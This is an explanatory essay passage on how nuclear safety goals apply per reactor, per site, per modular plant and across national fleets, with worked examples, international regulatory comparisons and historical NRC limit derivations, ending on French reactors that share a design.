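The NRC's reference plant would meet the American health objectives whether they applied per reactor or per site. At a site with six or eight reactors, the choice can determine whether the owner meets the goal. The choice also affects what owners build, because each kind of limit makes some arrangements easier to license than others.

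Regulators could choose among five main designs:

- keep a limit on each reactor's core damage frequency (CDF) and set none for the site
- apply the same number to the whole site
- divide that number equally among the site's reactors
- set a separate limit on accidents that damage two or more cores
- stop counting damaged cores, and limit the harm that the whole site may do to people

### Two test sites

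One hypothetical site has two reactors and another has six. Every reactor has a CDF of 5 in 100,000 a year, close to the American median. At the smaller site, a tenth of each reactor's core damage accidents also damage the other reactor's core, about the same share as at the reference plant. At the larger site, nine in ten accidents damage one core and the rest damage three on average.

A site with six such reactors has an average of 30 damaged cores per 100,000 years. The average accident damages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 cores, so the site has 25 accidents in that time, 2.5 of which damage several cores. The two-reactor site has 9.5 accidents over the same period, 0.5 of which damage both cores.

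The test of harm also depends on the chance that an accident kills a neighbour. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, report a calculation that used the worst values from the NRC's 1990 study of five plants. In that calculation, an average person within ten miles has a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer after core damage, and a person within a mile has a 3 in 100 chance of prompt death after a large early release. Suppose that one core damage accident in ten leads to such a release, and that the risks from different reactors add up.

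| Design | Limit | Two-reactor site | Six-reactor site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF limit for each reactor | 10 in 100,000 a year | 5, passes | 5, passes |
| Same CDF limit for the site | 10 in 100,000 a year | 9.5, just passes | 25, fails |
| Site limit divided among the reactors | 5 or 1.7 in 100,000 a year each | 5, just passes | 5, fails |
| Limit on accidents that damage several cores | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.5, passes | 2.5, fails |
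| Cancer objective for the site | 2 in a million a year | 0.4, passes | 1.2, passes |
| Prompt death objective for the site | 0.5 in a million a year | 0.3, passes | 0.9, fails |

The limit on accidents that damage several cores is also invented, because the survey by Gordon and colleagues lists no country that has one.

The six-reactor site fails every test that covers more than one reactor, apart from the cancer objective. But the results for harm depend heavily on the assumed releases. At the reference plant, the average release gave a neighbour a 1 in 2,500 chance of fatal cancer, a tenth of the value used here, and almost no chance of prompt death. With those figures, the cancer risk from the six reactors would be about 6 percent of the objective, and the site would easily pass both the cancer and prompt-death tests.

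### A site CDF limit favours reactors that fail together

For any number of identical reactors, the site core damage frequency (CDF) equals the number of reactors times the CDF of one, divided by the average number of cores damaged per accident. Stronger dependence between reactors raises that average, so it lowers the site CDF if the CDF of each reactor stays the same.

If every accident at the six-reactor site damaged all six cores, the site CDF would fall from 25 to 5 in 100,000 a year, half the limit. If the owner separated the reactors so well that they never failed together, the site CDF would rise to 30 in 100,000 a year, three times the limit. A limit on the site CDF alone therefore penalises owners for keeping their reactors independent.

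Dividing the limit among the reactors avoids this fault, because each reactor's share depends only on how many reactors there are. The regulator also does not need a multi-unit study. If each of six reactors stays within a sixth of the limit, the whole site will too, however strongly the reactors are linked. The requirement is slightly stricter, though. In the example, each reactor would need a CDF of 1.7 in 100,000, while the undivided site limit would allow 2. The owner also still gains nothing by making double accidents rarer.

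Tadakuni Hakata, a former member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, developed a method for calculating earthquake risk at sites with up to nine reactors and tried it on an imaginary site with five. *Multi-unit risk assessment of nuclear power plants* (Yang, 2018) gives the results as a site CDF of 2.3 in 100,000 a year and an average of 1.66 damaged cores per accident. *Earthquakes, Safety Goals, and Multi-Units (Oh My)* (Epstein, 2016) puts the site CDF at about three times that of one reactor, which is consistent with that average, since 5 / 1.66 is about 3. Because an accident damaged more than one core on average, the five reactors would count as only about three under a site limit.

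Single-reactor accidents may be more common, as Yang infers from the average of 1.66 damaged cores per accident, but the average alone can't show it. The average would be the same at a site where two accidents in three damage exactly two cores and the rest damage one, and at a site where one accident in six damages all five cores and the rest damage one. These sites would have the same site CDF, but their worst accidents would be very different. The average was also uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 1.22 to 2.47 cores.

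### A new reactor beside old ones

A site limit can block a new reactor that is much safer than its neighbours. The two-reactor test site already uses 9.5 in 100,000 of its allowance of 10 in 100,000. A third reactor with a CDF of 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the CDF of each existing reactor, would bring the total to about 10.5 in 100,000. The owner would have to improve the old reactors first or build at another site, where the new reactor would use only a tenth of the allowance.

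If the regulator divides the site's limit equally among its reactors, each reactor's share falls from 5 to 3.3 in 100,000 when the third reactor starts. Both old reactors then exceed their limits, although nothing about them has changed. If two companies own the reactors, one company's project could put the other over its limit.

A per-reactor limit does not count the risk that a new reactor adds to a site. Yang reports that the IAEA partly addressed this in 1999 by proposing objectives for new plants ten times stricter than those for existing ones. Existing plants should have a core damage frequency (CDF) below 1 in 10,000 a year and new ones below 1 in 100,000, and the objectives for large early releases are ten times lower still. Yang points out that this limits how much risk each new reactor adds. Ten new reactors that just met their objective would together add as much risk as one existing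 reactor that just met its own. The approach needs no multi-unit study and creates no conflict between owners. But existing reactors keep their higher limit, and the objective does not prevent ten new reactors from failing in the same earthquake.

An objective for harm is less strict on a new reactor. Under the test's pessimistic assumptions, the third reactor would add 4 in 100 million a year to a neighbour's cancer risk, or 2 percent of what the American objective allows for the whole site. The regulator would refuse it only if the existing reactors already used nearly all of that allowance. The NRC's advisory committee split over that case in 2005.

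### A limit on accidents that damage several cores

This kind of goal comes closest to addressing what people feared after Fukushima. An owner can meet it by separating reactors, varying their equipment, raising their flood walls or keeping enough staff and pumps for all of them at once. A new reactor of a different design on higher ground would add little to the figure, while another copy of the existing reactors on the same foundations would add more.

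A fixed limit also gets harder to meet as a site grows. Two reactors form one pair and six form fifteen. If each pair were equally likely to fail together, and larger combinations were rare, a six-reactor site would have about fifteen times as many multi-reactor accidents as a two-reactor site.

How much the larger combinations of damaged reactors matter depends on the cause of the accident. Yang summarises work by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute on a site with six reactors. The analysts estimated that events in which all six reactors lose grid power would lead to damage in at least one core 5.4 times in a million years. These accidents would damage one core in 92 percent of cases, two in 7 percent, and three in less than 1 percent. The frequency fell roughly tenfold with each extra core, and the values for five and six were too small to report. For grid failures, a limit on accidents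 that damage two or more cores would therefore be nearly the same as a limit on accidents that damage exactly two.

Strong earthquakes would not follow this pattern, because the shaking reaches every reactor. A limit based only on how often several cores fail also applies equally to an accident with two damaged cores and one with six. A regulator could correct for this by setting a stricter limit for each extra core, but would then need estimates of how often four or five reactors fail together, which analysts can hardly make.

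The whole-site metrics that the IAEA proposed in 2019 are of little use to a regulator without a number to compare them with. *Multi-Module Risk Assessments* (Wishart, Thornsbury and Maioli, 2026) reports that a forum of regulators, set up by the IAEA to discuss small reactors, found no accepted criteria for multi-unit risk. Any number would also depend on an uncertain calculation. At the reference plant, different assumptions about coupling could roughly halve the calculated frequency of double accidents or raise it by more than a factor of two. That much uncertainty could be acceptable in a guideline, but not in a licensing limit.

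### Small cores and harm to people

All the safety goal designs based on core damage frequency (CDF) count every damaged core equally, whatever its size. That works when the reactors are similar, but not when one site has both large reactors and small modules.

The common definition of a large release is 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. Kim and Kim note that this is 0.1 percent of the caesium in the core of a reactor with 1,800 megawatts of heat output. The whole core therefore holds about 100,000 terabecquerels, and a module of 180 megawatts would hold about 10,000 if the amount is proportional to power.

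Suppose ten such modules replace the large reactor, each with the same CDF. If they fail independently, the site has ten times as many core damage accidents, but each involves a tenth as much radioactive material, so the average amount in damaged cores per year is unchanged. The modules look ten times as dangerous as the large reactor by site CDF and equally safe by per-reactor CDF. Both comparisons are wrong because the modules' accidents are also less likely to be large. If half a percent of the caesium escapes, the large reactor releases 500 terabecquerels, well above the threshold, and a module releases 50, below it.

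A criterion based on releases accounts correctly for the size of a single module but misses combined releases. Three modules that each released 50 terabecquerels in the same storm would together exceed the threshold, though none would alone. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rocky Summit of the engineering firm Enercon raised this problem at an NRC conference session. He said US guidance still largely treats the units on a site in "silos", and asked how anyone would know that several small releases, each within the limits, had not added up to something serious.

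Kim and Kim's dose modelling suggests that the total release matters. When they simulated a release of 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 from a large Korean reactor, no area received a dose high enough to cause nausea, and hardly any reached the level at which American guidance recommends shelter or evacuation. With 1,000 terabecquerels, some areas reached each of these levels. Ten modules that each released 100 terabecquerels at the same time could therefore cause harm that a single one would not. They assumed one set of average weather conditions and no rain, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

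A limit on harm to people avoids these problems, because the analyst adds up everything the site might release. Epstein, a risk analyst at the engineering company Curtiss-Wright, argued for judging plants this way in an opinion paper for a 2016 conference panel. He wanted regulators to require rigorous studies of releases and health effects instead of setting targets for CDF and early releases. He wrote that the link between those targets and health relies on old release estimates, which are much higher than current ones, and on studies that considered one reactor at a time. After Fukushima, many regulators made the targets ten times stricter without studying how that would affect public health.

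He also wrote that many plants have trouble meeting the stricter targets once analysts include earthquakes and tsunamis, unless the analysts rely on "questionable screening, assumptions, and human action credits". Instrument records of earthquakes go back only about 100 years, but the targets concern events that happen once in 100,000 years or less often.

His point about earthquakes also applies to health estimates, since they start from the same accident frequencies, but a health limit leaves more margin. The reference plant missed the American CDF guideline but used only 3 percent of the cancer objective per reactor, so even a large error in the earthquake frequencies would not change whether it met that objective. A limit on harm is easier to meet with strong containments and small cores, but also with optimistic evacuation plans and sites where few people live close by.

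A goal based on health risk can also miss other damage that people care about. A plant could meet the American health objectives and still have fairly frequent accidents that killed nobody but cost billions and ended public support for nuclear power.

Limits on harm therefore suit the whole site, while a CDF limit per reactor remains useful as a test of the design. A guideline for accidents that damage several cores would cover the weakness they share. A site CDF is the least useful limit, though analysts will still need to calculate it.

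### What regulators do now

Gordon and colleagues' survey of national rules as of 2024 treats how to define a safety goal for a whole site as still an open question, and mentions measures of harm to people as one option. Shahen Poghosyan of the IAEA told the NRC conference session that analysts still have a "one reactor at the time mindset", although nearly 80 percent of the world's nuclear sites have more than one reactor.

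| Country | Core damage and releases | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No criterion listed | Deaths: whole site. Accident doses: each facility |
| South Korea | Per reactor-year | Each reactor |
| Japan | Per reactor-year | No criterion listed |
| Canada | Per reactor-year | No criterion listed |
| United States | Per reactor-year | People near a "nuclear power plant" |

The British regulator applies two accident risk targets to the whole site. Each has a Basic Safety Level, which new facilities should at least meet, and a lower Basic Safety Objective, below which the regulator generally does not seek further improvements. For the risk that a site's accidents kill a given person outside it, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people, the level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million.

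On the test's assumptions, the two-reactor site would add about 0.7 in a million a year to a close neighbour's risk of death, and would meet the objective. The six-reactor site would add about 2.1 in a million. That is almost fifty times below the level, but the regulator would still have reason to ask for improvements. If the regulator looked at one reactor at a time, each of the six would be at about a third of the objective, and the regulator would not ask for improvements.

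The British targets for accident doses apply to each facility. For accidents that could give someone outside the site more than 1,000 millisieverts, a dose that causes radiation sickness, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million. (The survey's table gives the unit as sieverts, which must be a slip, since 1,000 sieverts is far beyond a fatal dose.) If each reactor counts as a facility, a site with six could have such accidents six times as often as the target allows for one. The site targets for deaths limit the combined harm from all the facilities.

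The Dutch criteria limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. They also limit accidents that kill more than ten people promptly, and the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. It is 1 in 10 million a year for 100 deaths and 1 in 40 million for 200. If two reactors released material together and killed twice as many people as one, the accident would therefore have to be four times as rare, even though the rule doesn't depend on the number of reactors. Whether the criteria apply to a reactor or a site makes little difference so far, because the country has only one operating power reactor.

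South Korea's health criteria are 5 in 10 million a year for early deaths and 1 in a million a year for later ones, and analysts calculate the risks for each reactor separately. Kori had eight reactors when Yang wrote. Using the worst-case values from the 1990 study, a reactor that just met the core damage frequency objective for existing plants, 1 in 10,000 a year, would add 4 in 10 million to a neighbour's annual cancer risk. Eight such reactors would add 3.2 in a million, over three times the criterion, even though each reactor met it individually. Better estimates of releases would probably lower these figures a great deal, as they did at the reference plant.

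In Korea, an operator can't make a change that raises a reactor's CDF by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The objective for a new reactor is a CDF of the same size, so a new reactor may add as much to the site's CDF as the largest permitted change to an existing one. No criterion in the survey covers the site's total.

Yang argues that Korea has more reason to worry than the United States, because it has many reactors per site and more people living around them. Limits on an average neighbour's risk would not reflect how many people live nearby, so Korea would also need a target for the risk of accidents that kill many people, like the British one.

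In July 2006, almost five years before Fukushima, Japan's regulator, then the Nuclear Safety Commission, required plants to account for the effects of several reactors on a site when meeting its performance goals for core damage and containment failure, according to Epstein. Gordon and colleagues list the current objectives as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, 1 in 100,000 for containment failure and 1 in a million for a release of 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, with no site criterion. Kim and Kim write that an interim report in Japan also considered limits of 1 in a million a year for a person's risk of prompt death and of fatal cancer, but their survey does not include these among the criteria in use.

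**Canada.** Canadian reactors share more facilities than most. Several reactors on a site may use one main control room and one vacuum building, which relieves the pressure in a reactor building after an accident. Contamination of the control room could disrupt every reactor that depends on it. Yang warns that such a site might have a high multi-unit risk if several reactors had severe accidents at once. After Fukushima, the Canadian regulator was the first in the world to require operators to assess multi-unit risk. Canadian analysts also developed a whole-site assessment for Pickering, which had eight reactors.

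Canadian operators have to study accidents at several reactors, and the results can guide improvements, but the survey lists no limit for the risk of the whole site. The Canadian criteria it reports are still per reactor-year. For example, new plants should have a CDF below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and releases that force people to move away for a long time should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

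Some European countries have extended their criteria beyond the reactor core to include the spent fuel pool. The Swiss regulator has an objective of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for fuel damage, and Czech operators include the pool in their criteria for large early releases. These criteria still don't cover other reactors on the same site.

According to Yang, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was reviewing a proposal to treat core damage at several reactors as a "generic issue", its category for safety problems that affect many plants, when the Fukushima accident happened. The screening panel found the risk to be low even on cautious assumptions and dropped the issue from the generic-issues programme, partly because the tools to estimate the risk properly did not exist yet. Yang considers the decision specific to American conditions, since most US sites have no more than two reactors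 and many are in thinly populated areas. The finding therefore doesn't show that the risk is low at Kori or Pickering.

According to an NRC staff document, the Commission also responded to a 2010 paper by telling its staff that the existing safety goals were sufficient for new plants. The goals kept their ambiguous reference to people near a "plant".

### Plants made of many small reactors

When a power station has twelve small reactors in one building, regulators have to decide on what basis a safety goal applies, such as per reactor or for the whole site. The American rules for such stations have developed piecemeal and use several different bases.

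Under the rule that certified the NuScale design, a small pressurised water reactor, each module is a "nuclear power unit". Wishart and colleagues note that the minimum number of operators on a shift depends on how many units are running. Twelve modules therefore count as twelve units for staffing.

For accident risk, the NRC has a review procedure for small pressurised water reactors of this kind. Its draft guidance of 2014 defines a multi-module station as one whose modules can each run safely without the others but share a building, with no barrier to keep an event at one from physically affecting the next. Wishart and colleagues observe that the definition would also fit Canada's large four-reactor stations. An applicant first assesses the risk of a single module. If the application covers several, the reviewers check two more things:

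- The applicant has searched systematically for accident sequences, including serious human errors, that lead to core damage or large releases at several modules.
- The applicant has chosen design features and operating strategies that prevent those sequences, and has shown that they do not contribute significantly to risk.

This is in effect a separate, unquantified limit on multi-module accidents. A designer must look for and address such accidents, but the word "significantly" leaves the threshold to the reviewers. The procedure also sets no limit on single-module accidents added up across the station, so a larger station can have more of them.

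The industry's own method counts accidents per plant rather than per reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, set it out in NEI 18-04, its guidance for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, and the NRC staff have endorsed the guidance. Frequencies are per plant-year, and a plant may have one or more modules. The method adds up accidents across modules, so an accident that happens once in 10,000 years at each module counts as once in about 830 years at a plant with twelve. Wishart and colleagues describe this as applying the single-unit metric to a site with several modules.

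The newest American rule moves in the same direction, but it defines a plant by what the application covers. The NRC finalised Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type, in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that the rule took effect on 29 April and is optional. *§ 53.020 Definitions*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a "commercial nuclear plant" as one or more reactors and their supporting facilities, including the sources of radioactive material "for which a license, certification, or approval is being sought". All the modules in one application therefore belong to one plant, together with their fuel storage if the application covers it.

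A site can contain more than one plant. The definition of a plant excludes older reactors on the same site, because they have their own licences, and it would also exclude modules that the owner applied for separately. The same section defines an early site permit as approval of a site for "one or more commercial nuclear plants", so the NRC expected that a site might have several. An owner who added four modules at a time in three applications could have three plants on one site, each with its own analysis.

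Part 53 also sets no number. The eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires each plant's risk analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet performance objectives acceptable to the NRC. An earlier draft would have made the health objectives binding limits. According to comments on that draft, which the NRC published, the paragraph was deleted because the Commission had meant the safety goals to apply to plants in general, not to individual ones. Before the final rule, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called for the NRC and industry to agree on specific metrics through workshops. It also cautioned that no such metric could show on its own that a plant is safe enough.

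The Commission's argument against binding limits has some force for a single plant, since the uncertainties are large and the objectives were designed as a benchmark for the whole industry. But without a binding limit, an applicant with twelve modules has to propose an objective and persuade the staff to accept it. Two applicants could reach different answers on whether the objective applies to each module or to all of them together.

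In 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations, following a presidential order of May 2025. The executive summary of its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists many changes, including to construction, emergency planning and quality assurance, but no risk limit for a whole site. Under one proposal, the NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas but would allow reactors in denser ones if an assessment showed that the benefits to society justified the risks to it. Such an assessment would be incomplete if it ignored other reactors at the same site.

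Wishart and colleagues, who work for the Electric Power Research Institute and the reactor maker Westinghouse, conclude that existing multi-unit methods suit most modular plants, because many designs place modules side by side as separate units. They see harder cases where several reactors share a pool, building or turbine system. In some designs for very small reactors, the operator would replace each module at the end of its life and leave the old one on the site to cool. The number of radioactive sources would then grow while the number of running reactors stayed the same, and a limit per running reactor would not cover the old modules.

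Some developers also want to control reactors remotely from a regional centre, which has no precedent and no regulatory approval. One crew, or one fault in the centre's equipment, could then affect reactors at several sites. Even a site-wide safety goal would not cover this shared risk.

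## What does a per-reactor goal imply for a fleet of hundreds?

Regulators set accident goals for single reactors and, in a few countries, for sites. Estimating how often a whole country should expect an accident requires multiplying the frequency per reactor by the number of reactors.

The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* table of 17 January 2026 lists 415 operating reactors in 31 countries and another 23 in suspended operation, 19 of them in Japan. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* counts 443 "operable" reactors, including the suspended ones. The remaining difference of five comes mostly from China, where the association counts seven more reactors than the IAEA. Both sources count 94 reactors in the United States and 57 in France. The table in this section uses 440 reactors for the world and the formula from the first section,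 which assumes that accidents are independent.

| Fleet | Reactors | Average interval at 1 in 10,000 | Chance in 20 years | Average interval at 1 in 100,000 | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 57 | 175 years | 11% | 1,750 years | 1% |
| United States | 94 | 106 years | 17% | 1,060 years | 2% |
| European Union | 98 | 102 years | 18% | 1,020 years | 2% |
| World | 440 | 23 years | 59% | 230 years | 8% |

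If every reactor in the world just met the American guideline of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be an accident somewhere about once every 20 years. With a goal of 1 in 100,000, there would probably not be another in a lifetime.

The table shows what the goals would allow. Siu and colleagues estimated the actual chance of a core damage accident anywhere in the United States at about 0.005 a year, or 5 percent over ten years. That is about one accident every 200 years, half as often as the guideline would allow.

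Siu and colleagues made the same calculation with the studies that plant owners finished in the mid-1990s, and got 0.01 a year for a fleet of 100 reactors. They attribute the drop since then partly to changes at the plants and partly to better models. The NRC's 1975 study had also implied 0.005 a year for 100 reactors, but they call the match largely a coincidence, since that study did not estimate the risk from earthquakes, fires or floods.

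The estimate covers accidents that start while a reactor is running and assumes that the fleet will stay as it is. Siu and colleagues say that this assumption is clearly untrue, because the rules changed a good deal after Fukushima. The estimate also has no uncertainty range, although the estimates behind it may be wrong by a factor of ten. If analysts everywhere make the same mistake, for example about how often strong earthquakes happen, adding up 94 reactors does not cancel it out.

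Adding up CDF across the fleet also shows which reactors' improvement would reduce the total most. The American estimates run from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, so one reactor at the top of the range adds as much to the national total as 25 at the bottom. If ten reactors were at the top, halving their CDF would cut the national total by about 11 percent, whereas reducing the CDF of ten of the safest reactors to zero would cut it by less than 1 percent. Yet all 94 may meet the guideline, and a regulator who checks them one by one would then have no particular reason to start with the ten riskiest.

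### Limits that started from a fleet

Some of the earliest American limits were derived from a goal for the whole country, including the Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 limit on serious accidents of 1 in a million per reactor-year. *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses* (Ernst, 1978), an internal NRC memo with a draft attached, gives the derivation. The staff wanted the country to have no more than one serious accident in 1,000 years. They assumed it would eventually have 1,000 reactors and divided that limit equally among them.

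They then gave a tenth of that allowance, 1 in 10 million, to the "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), an accident in which a fairly ordinary disturbance requires the reactor to shut down and it fails to.

By 1978 the staff expected closer to 500 reactors by the year 2000. Keeping to one serious accident in 1,000 years would then have allowed a chance of 2 in a million per reactor-year, twice the old limit. But in the draft, the staff raised the limit for ATWS alone to 1 in a million, ten times the old figure, and expected the total for all accidents that exceeded the siting rules' dose limits to be below 1 in 100,000. With 500 reactors, that total would allow one such accident every 200 years.

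The staff justified this by comparing nuclear accidents with other dangers. They wrote that even a very conservative analysis of 500 reactors put the risk slightly below the risk to people on the ground from crashing aircraft. In the draft, the staff had moved from considering how often the country would have an accident to considering whether nuclear power was more dangerous than things people already accepted. The 1986 goals also compared nuclear power with other risks.

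The United States never had 500 reactors, let alone 1,000. For today's 94, the 1973 target of one serious accident in 1,000 years would allow a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times the limit that the staff derived from their forecast. The owner of a plant designed in 1973 to meet that limit would have paid for safety margins that the target required only because the forecast included about 900 reactors that were never built.

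The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* points out that the objective for this type of accident meant one accident in 100,000 years across a fleet of 100 reactors. Nobody could check whether the plants met it. Some people at the time thought existing designs were well within it, while others put the frequency as high as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, or one accident every ten years in the same fleet.

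The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, presented its main results for a fleet. It estimated that an average American had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying promptly in an accident at any of the 100 plants expected by about 1980. One question in its summary was how likely a meltdown would be in 2000 with 1,000 reactors running. Ernst quotes the study's core melt frequency as 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have an average of one core melt every 20 years, if the later reactors are no safer than the two that the study examined.

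The same multiplication troubled Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who had run Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *The future of nuclear energy*, Weinberg (1981) counted about 500 large reactors in 36 countries that were operating or soon would be. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt a year, there would be one every 40 years on average. He thought a major commitment to nuclear power was possible only if designers made plant-disabling accidents less likely and the public learned to accept fairly remote risks.

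MIT's 2003 study *The Future of Nuclear Power* considered a world that would build up to about 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the middle of the century. It estimated that the technology of the time would lead to about four core damage accidents over 50 years. It judged that one or fewer would be tolerable, and recommended a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Four accidents at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 correspond to 40,000 reactor-years, or an average of 800 reactors over the 50 years. At the recommended frequency, the expected number of accidents falls to 0.4.

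The NRC's advisory committee had proposed a different kind of limit in 1980, on deaths per ten billion kilowatt-hours. American reactors generated 785.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association. Across today's fleet, the committee's goal of fewer than 2 delayed cancer deaths per ten billion would allow about 157 a year, and its upper limit of 10 would allow about 790. The limits for early deaths were five times lower. According to the NRC's history, the committee also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people, using a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2. If that is an exponent, as is usual, one accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as nearly 4,000.

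Under such a rule, the permitted number of deaths rises with the amount of electricity generated, so the rule never stops a fleet from growing. The 1973 target did not rise with output, so each additional reactor tightened the limit on all the others.

### Bernthal's proposal

When the Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, Commissioner Frederick Bernthal added separate views asking for limits on the US fleet as a whole. He wanted no more than one severe core damage accident per 100 years and no more than one accident with substantial damage outside the plant per 1,000 years. He also wanted an objective for the risk to the entire US population. The Commission adopted none of these as goals.

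For a fleet of about 100 reactors, his first limit averages 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the figure the NRC later used as its guideline. His second limit would allow only one severe accident in ten to do substantial damage outside the plant, so it in effect required containments.

On current estimates, the fleet would pass. Siu and colleagues' average core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year, which for 94 reactors gives one core damage accident in about 210 years. Their average for large early releases is 4 in a million, which gives one in about 2,700 years. The second margin is smaller than it looks because the estimate excludes releases that come after people have left, which can still contaminate a great deal of land. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only large early release so far, so Fukushima is excluded.

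Others at the time expected much worse. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 1999) quotes a warning made after Chernobyl that the country could expect a core meltdown within 20 years, perhaps with a release as large as Chernobyl's. For 100 reactors, one meltdown in 20 years is a rate of 5 per 10,000 reactor-years, five times what Bernthal's limit would have allowed.

In a fleet average, ninety very safe reactors could make up for four bad ones, but the people living beside those four would get no benefit from the other ninety. Bernthal's limits would therefore have had to supplement limits for each reactor.

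His request for an objective covering the whole population dealt with a different gap. The NRC measures the Commission's societal goal by the average cancer risk of people within ten miles of a plant. This leaves out everyone farther away and every other plant, although the goal compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity and so seems to cover the whole country.

The effect on a national total is easy to see with an invented population of 100,000 people within ten miles of each reactor. If each reactor used the full objective of 2 in a million a year, it would cause an average of 0.2 cancer deaths a year among those people, and 94 reactors would cause about 19. A fleet of 400 would cause 80, with every plant still just meeting the objective. (At the risk calculated for the reference plant, 94 reactors would cause about 0.6.)

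Those figures cover only people within ten miles, but a large accident can expose people much farther away. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* (2010) gives 31 prompt deaths for Chernobyl, and up to 33,000 later deaths over 70 years if even tiny doses carry a proportionate risk. On that assumption, natural background radiation would cause about 50 million deaths over the same period, so the estimate must cover hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them far outside ten miles. It is disputed whether the 33,000 deaths are real, since nobody could detect them among so many other deaths. But anyone who accepts the assumption within ten miles has little reason to reject it farther out.

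### Why a national cap is hard to apply

A regulator licenses one reactor at a time, and no reactor would exceed a national risk cap on its own. Suppose a country caps the expected rate of core damage accidents at one per 100 years, and its existing reactors already use 95 percent of that allowance. Even a reactor with the safest available design could push the total over the limit. The regulator could refuse the application, or make dozens of existing owners pay for improvements so that a competitor can build. The third reactor at a crowded site raises the same problem, but here it involves owners across the whole country.

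Fleet growth is also hard to predict. The World Nuclear Association lists 79 reactors under construction, 122 planned and 336 proposed, and warns that the timing of the proposals is very uncertain. If all of them started and none of today's reactors closed, the world would have 980. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per reactor each year, that fleet would have an accident about every ten years. But over the 20 years to 2024, 102 reactors started and 106 closed. Setting per-reactor limits in 2005 on the assumption that the fleet would double would have repeated the mistake of 1973.

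Most growth would be in China, where the association counts 65 operable reactors and 222 more under construction, planned or proposed. If all 65 just met China's limit for existing plants (1 in 10,000 a year) and all 222 just met its limit for new ones (1 in 100,000 a year), the country would average one accident about every 115 years. If the new reactors only had to match the old ones, it would average one about every 35 years. Stricter limits for new plants therefore achieve much of what a fleet cap would, without anyone having to calculate the cap or divide it up. They don't reduce the risk from existing reactors, which account for three quarters of the total in the first case.

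Dividing a fleet's risk allowance among its reactors raises questions of fairness that engineering can't settle. Equal shares per reactor favour large reactors, which sell more electricity for the same allowance. Shares per megawatt would remove that advantage, but an old reactor might not be able to meet its share at a reasonable cost. Shares based on what each plant can achieve would reward the owners who had done the least to improve safety.

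National caps also produce odd results when countries have fleets of different sizes. With a cap of one accident per 100 years, the United States would need an average CDF of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Slovenia, with one reactor, could have a CDF of 1 in 100 per year, which no regulator or neighbouring country would accept. The EU's fleet of 98 reactors is slightly larger than the American one but spread over twelve countries, so a cap on the whole fleet would need twelve governments to agree on shares. France, with 57 of the reactors, would use most of the allowance.

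The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that a serious accident in one country may significantly affect its neighbours. Austria has no power reactors, so its exposure depends on limits set by other countries. The relevant fleet for its residents is every reactor within a few hundred kilometres, whichever country licensed it.

A more basic objection is that a fixed cap may lead to more deaths. The agency cites an estimate that airborne particles caused 960,000 premature deaths in 2000, about 30 percent of them due to energy sources. A cap that kept a country from replacing coal plants with reactors could easily kill more people than the accidents it prevented would have. On health grounds, a limit per kilowatt-hour makes much more sense.

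But a fixed cap can be defended on the same grounds. According to the agency, nuclear construction slowed dramatically around the world after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an accident in one country leads other governments to close reactors or cancel new ones, and fossil fuels fill the gap, then the number of accidents matters well beyond the harm each one does. The public responds to how often accidents happen, and a bigger fleet doesn't obviously make people willing to accept more of them.

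### Reactors that share a design

The arithmetic so far assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. That is reasonable for most causes, since an earthquake in Japan, for example, doesn't affect reactors in France. Shared designs are an exception. France is the clearest example, because its operator, EDF, built its reactors in a few standard series.

In late 2021 EDF found cracks in pipes of the safety injection system at Civaux 1, one of four 1,450-megawatt reactors. This system supplies water to the core if a coolant pipe breaks. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in contact with hot water. EDF shut the other three reactors of the series as a precaution, then found the same cracking at Penly 1, part of an older 1,300-megawatt series. In spring 2022 twelve reactors were out of service for checks or repairs. EDF traced the problem largely to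 the layout of the pipes, which is the same at every reactor in a series.

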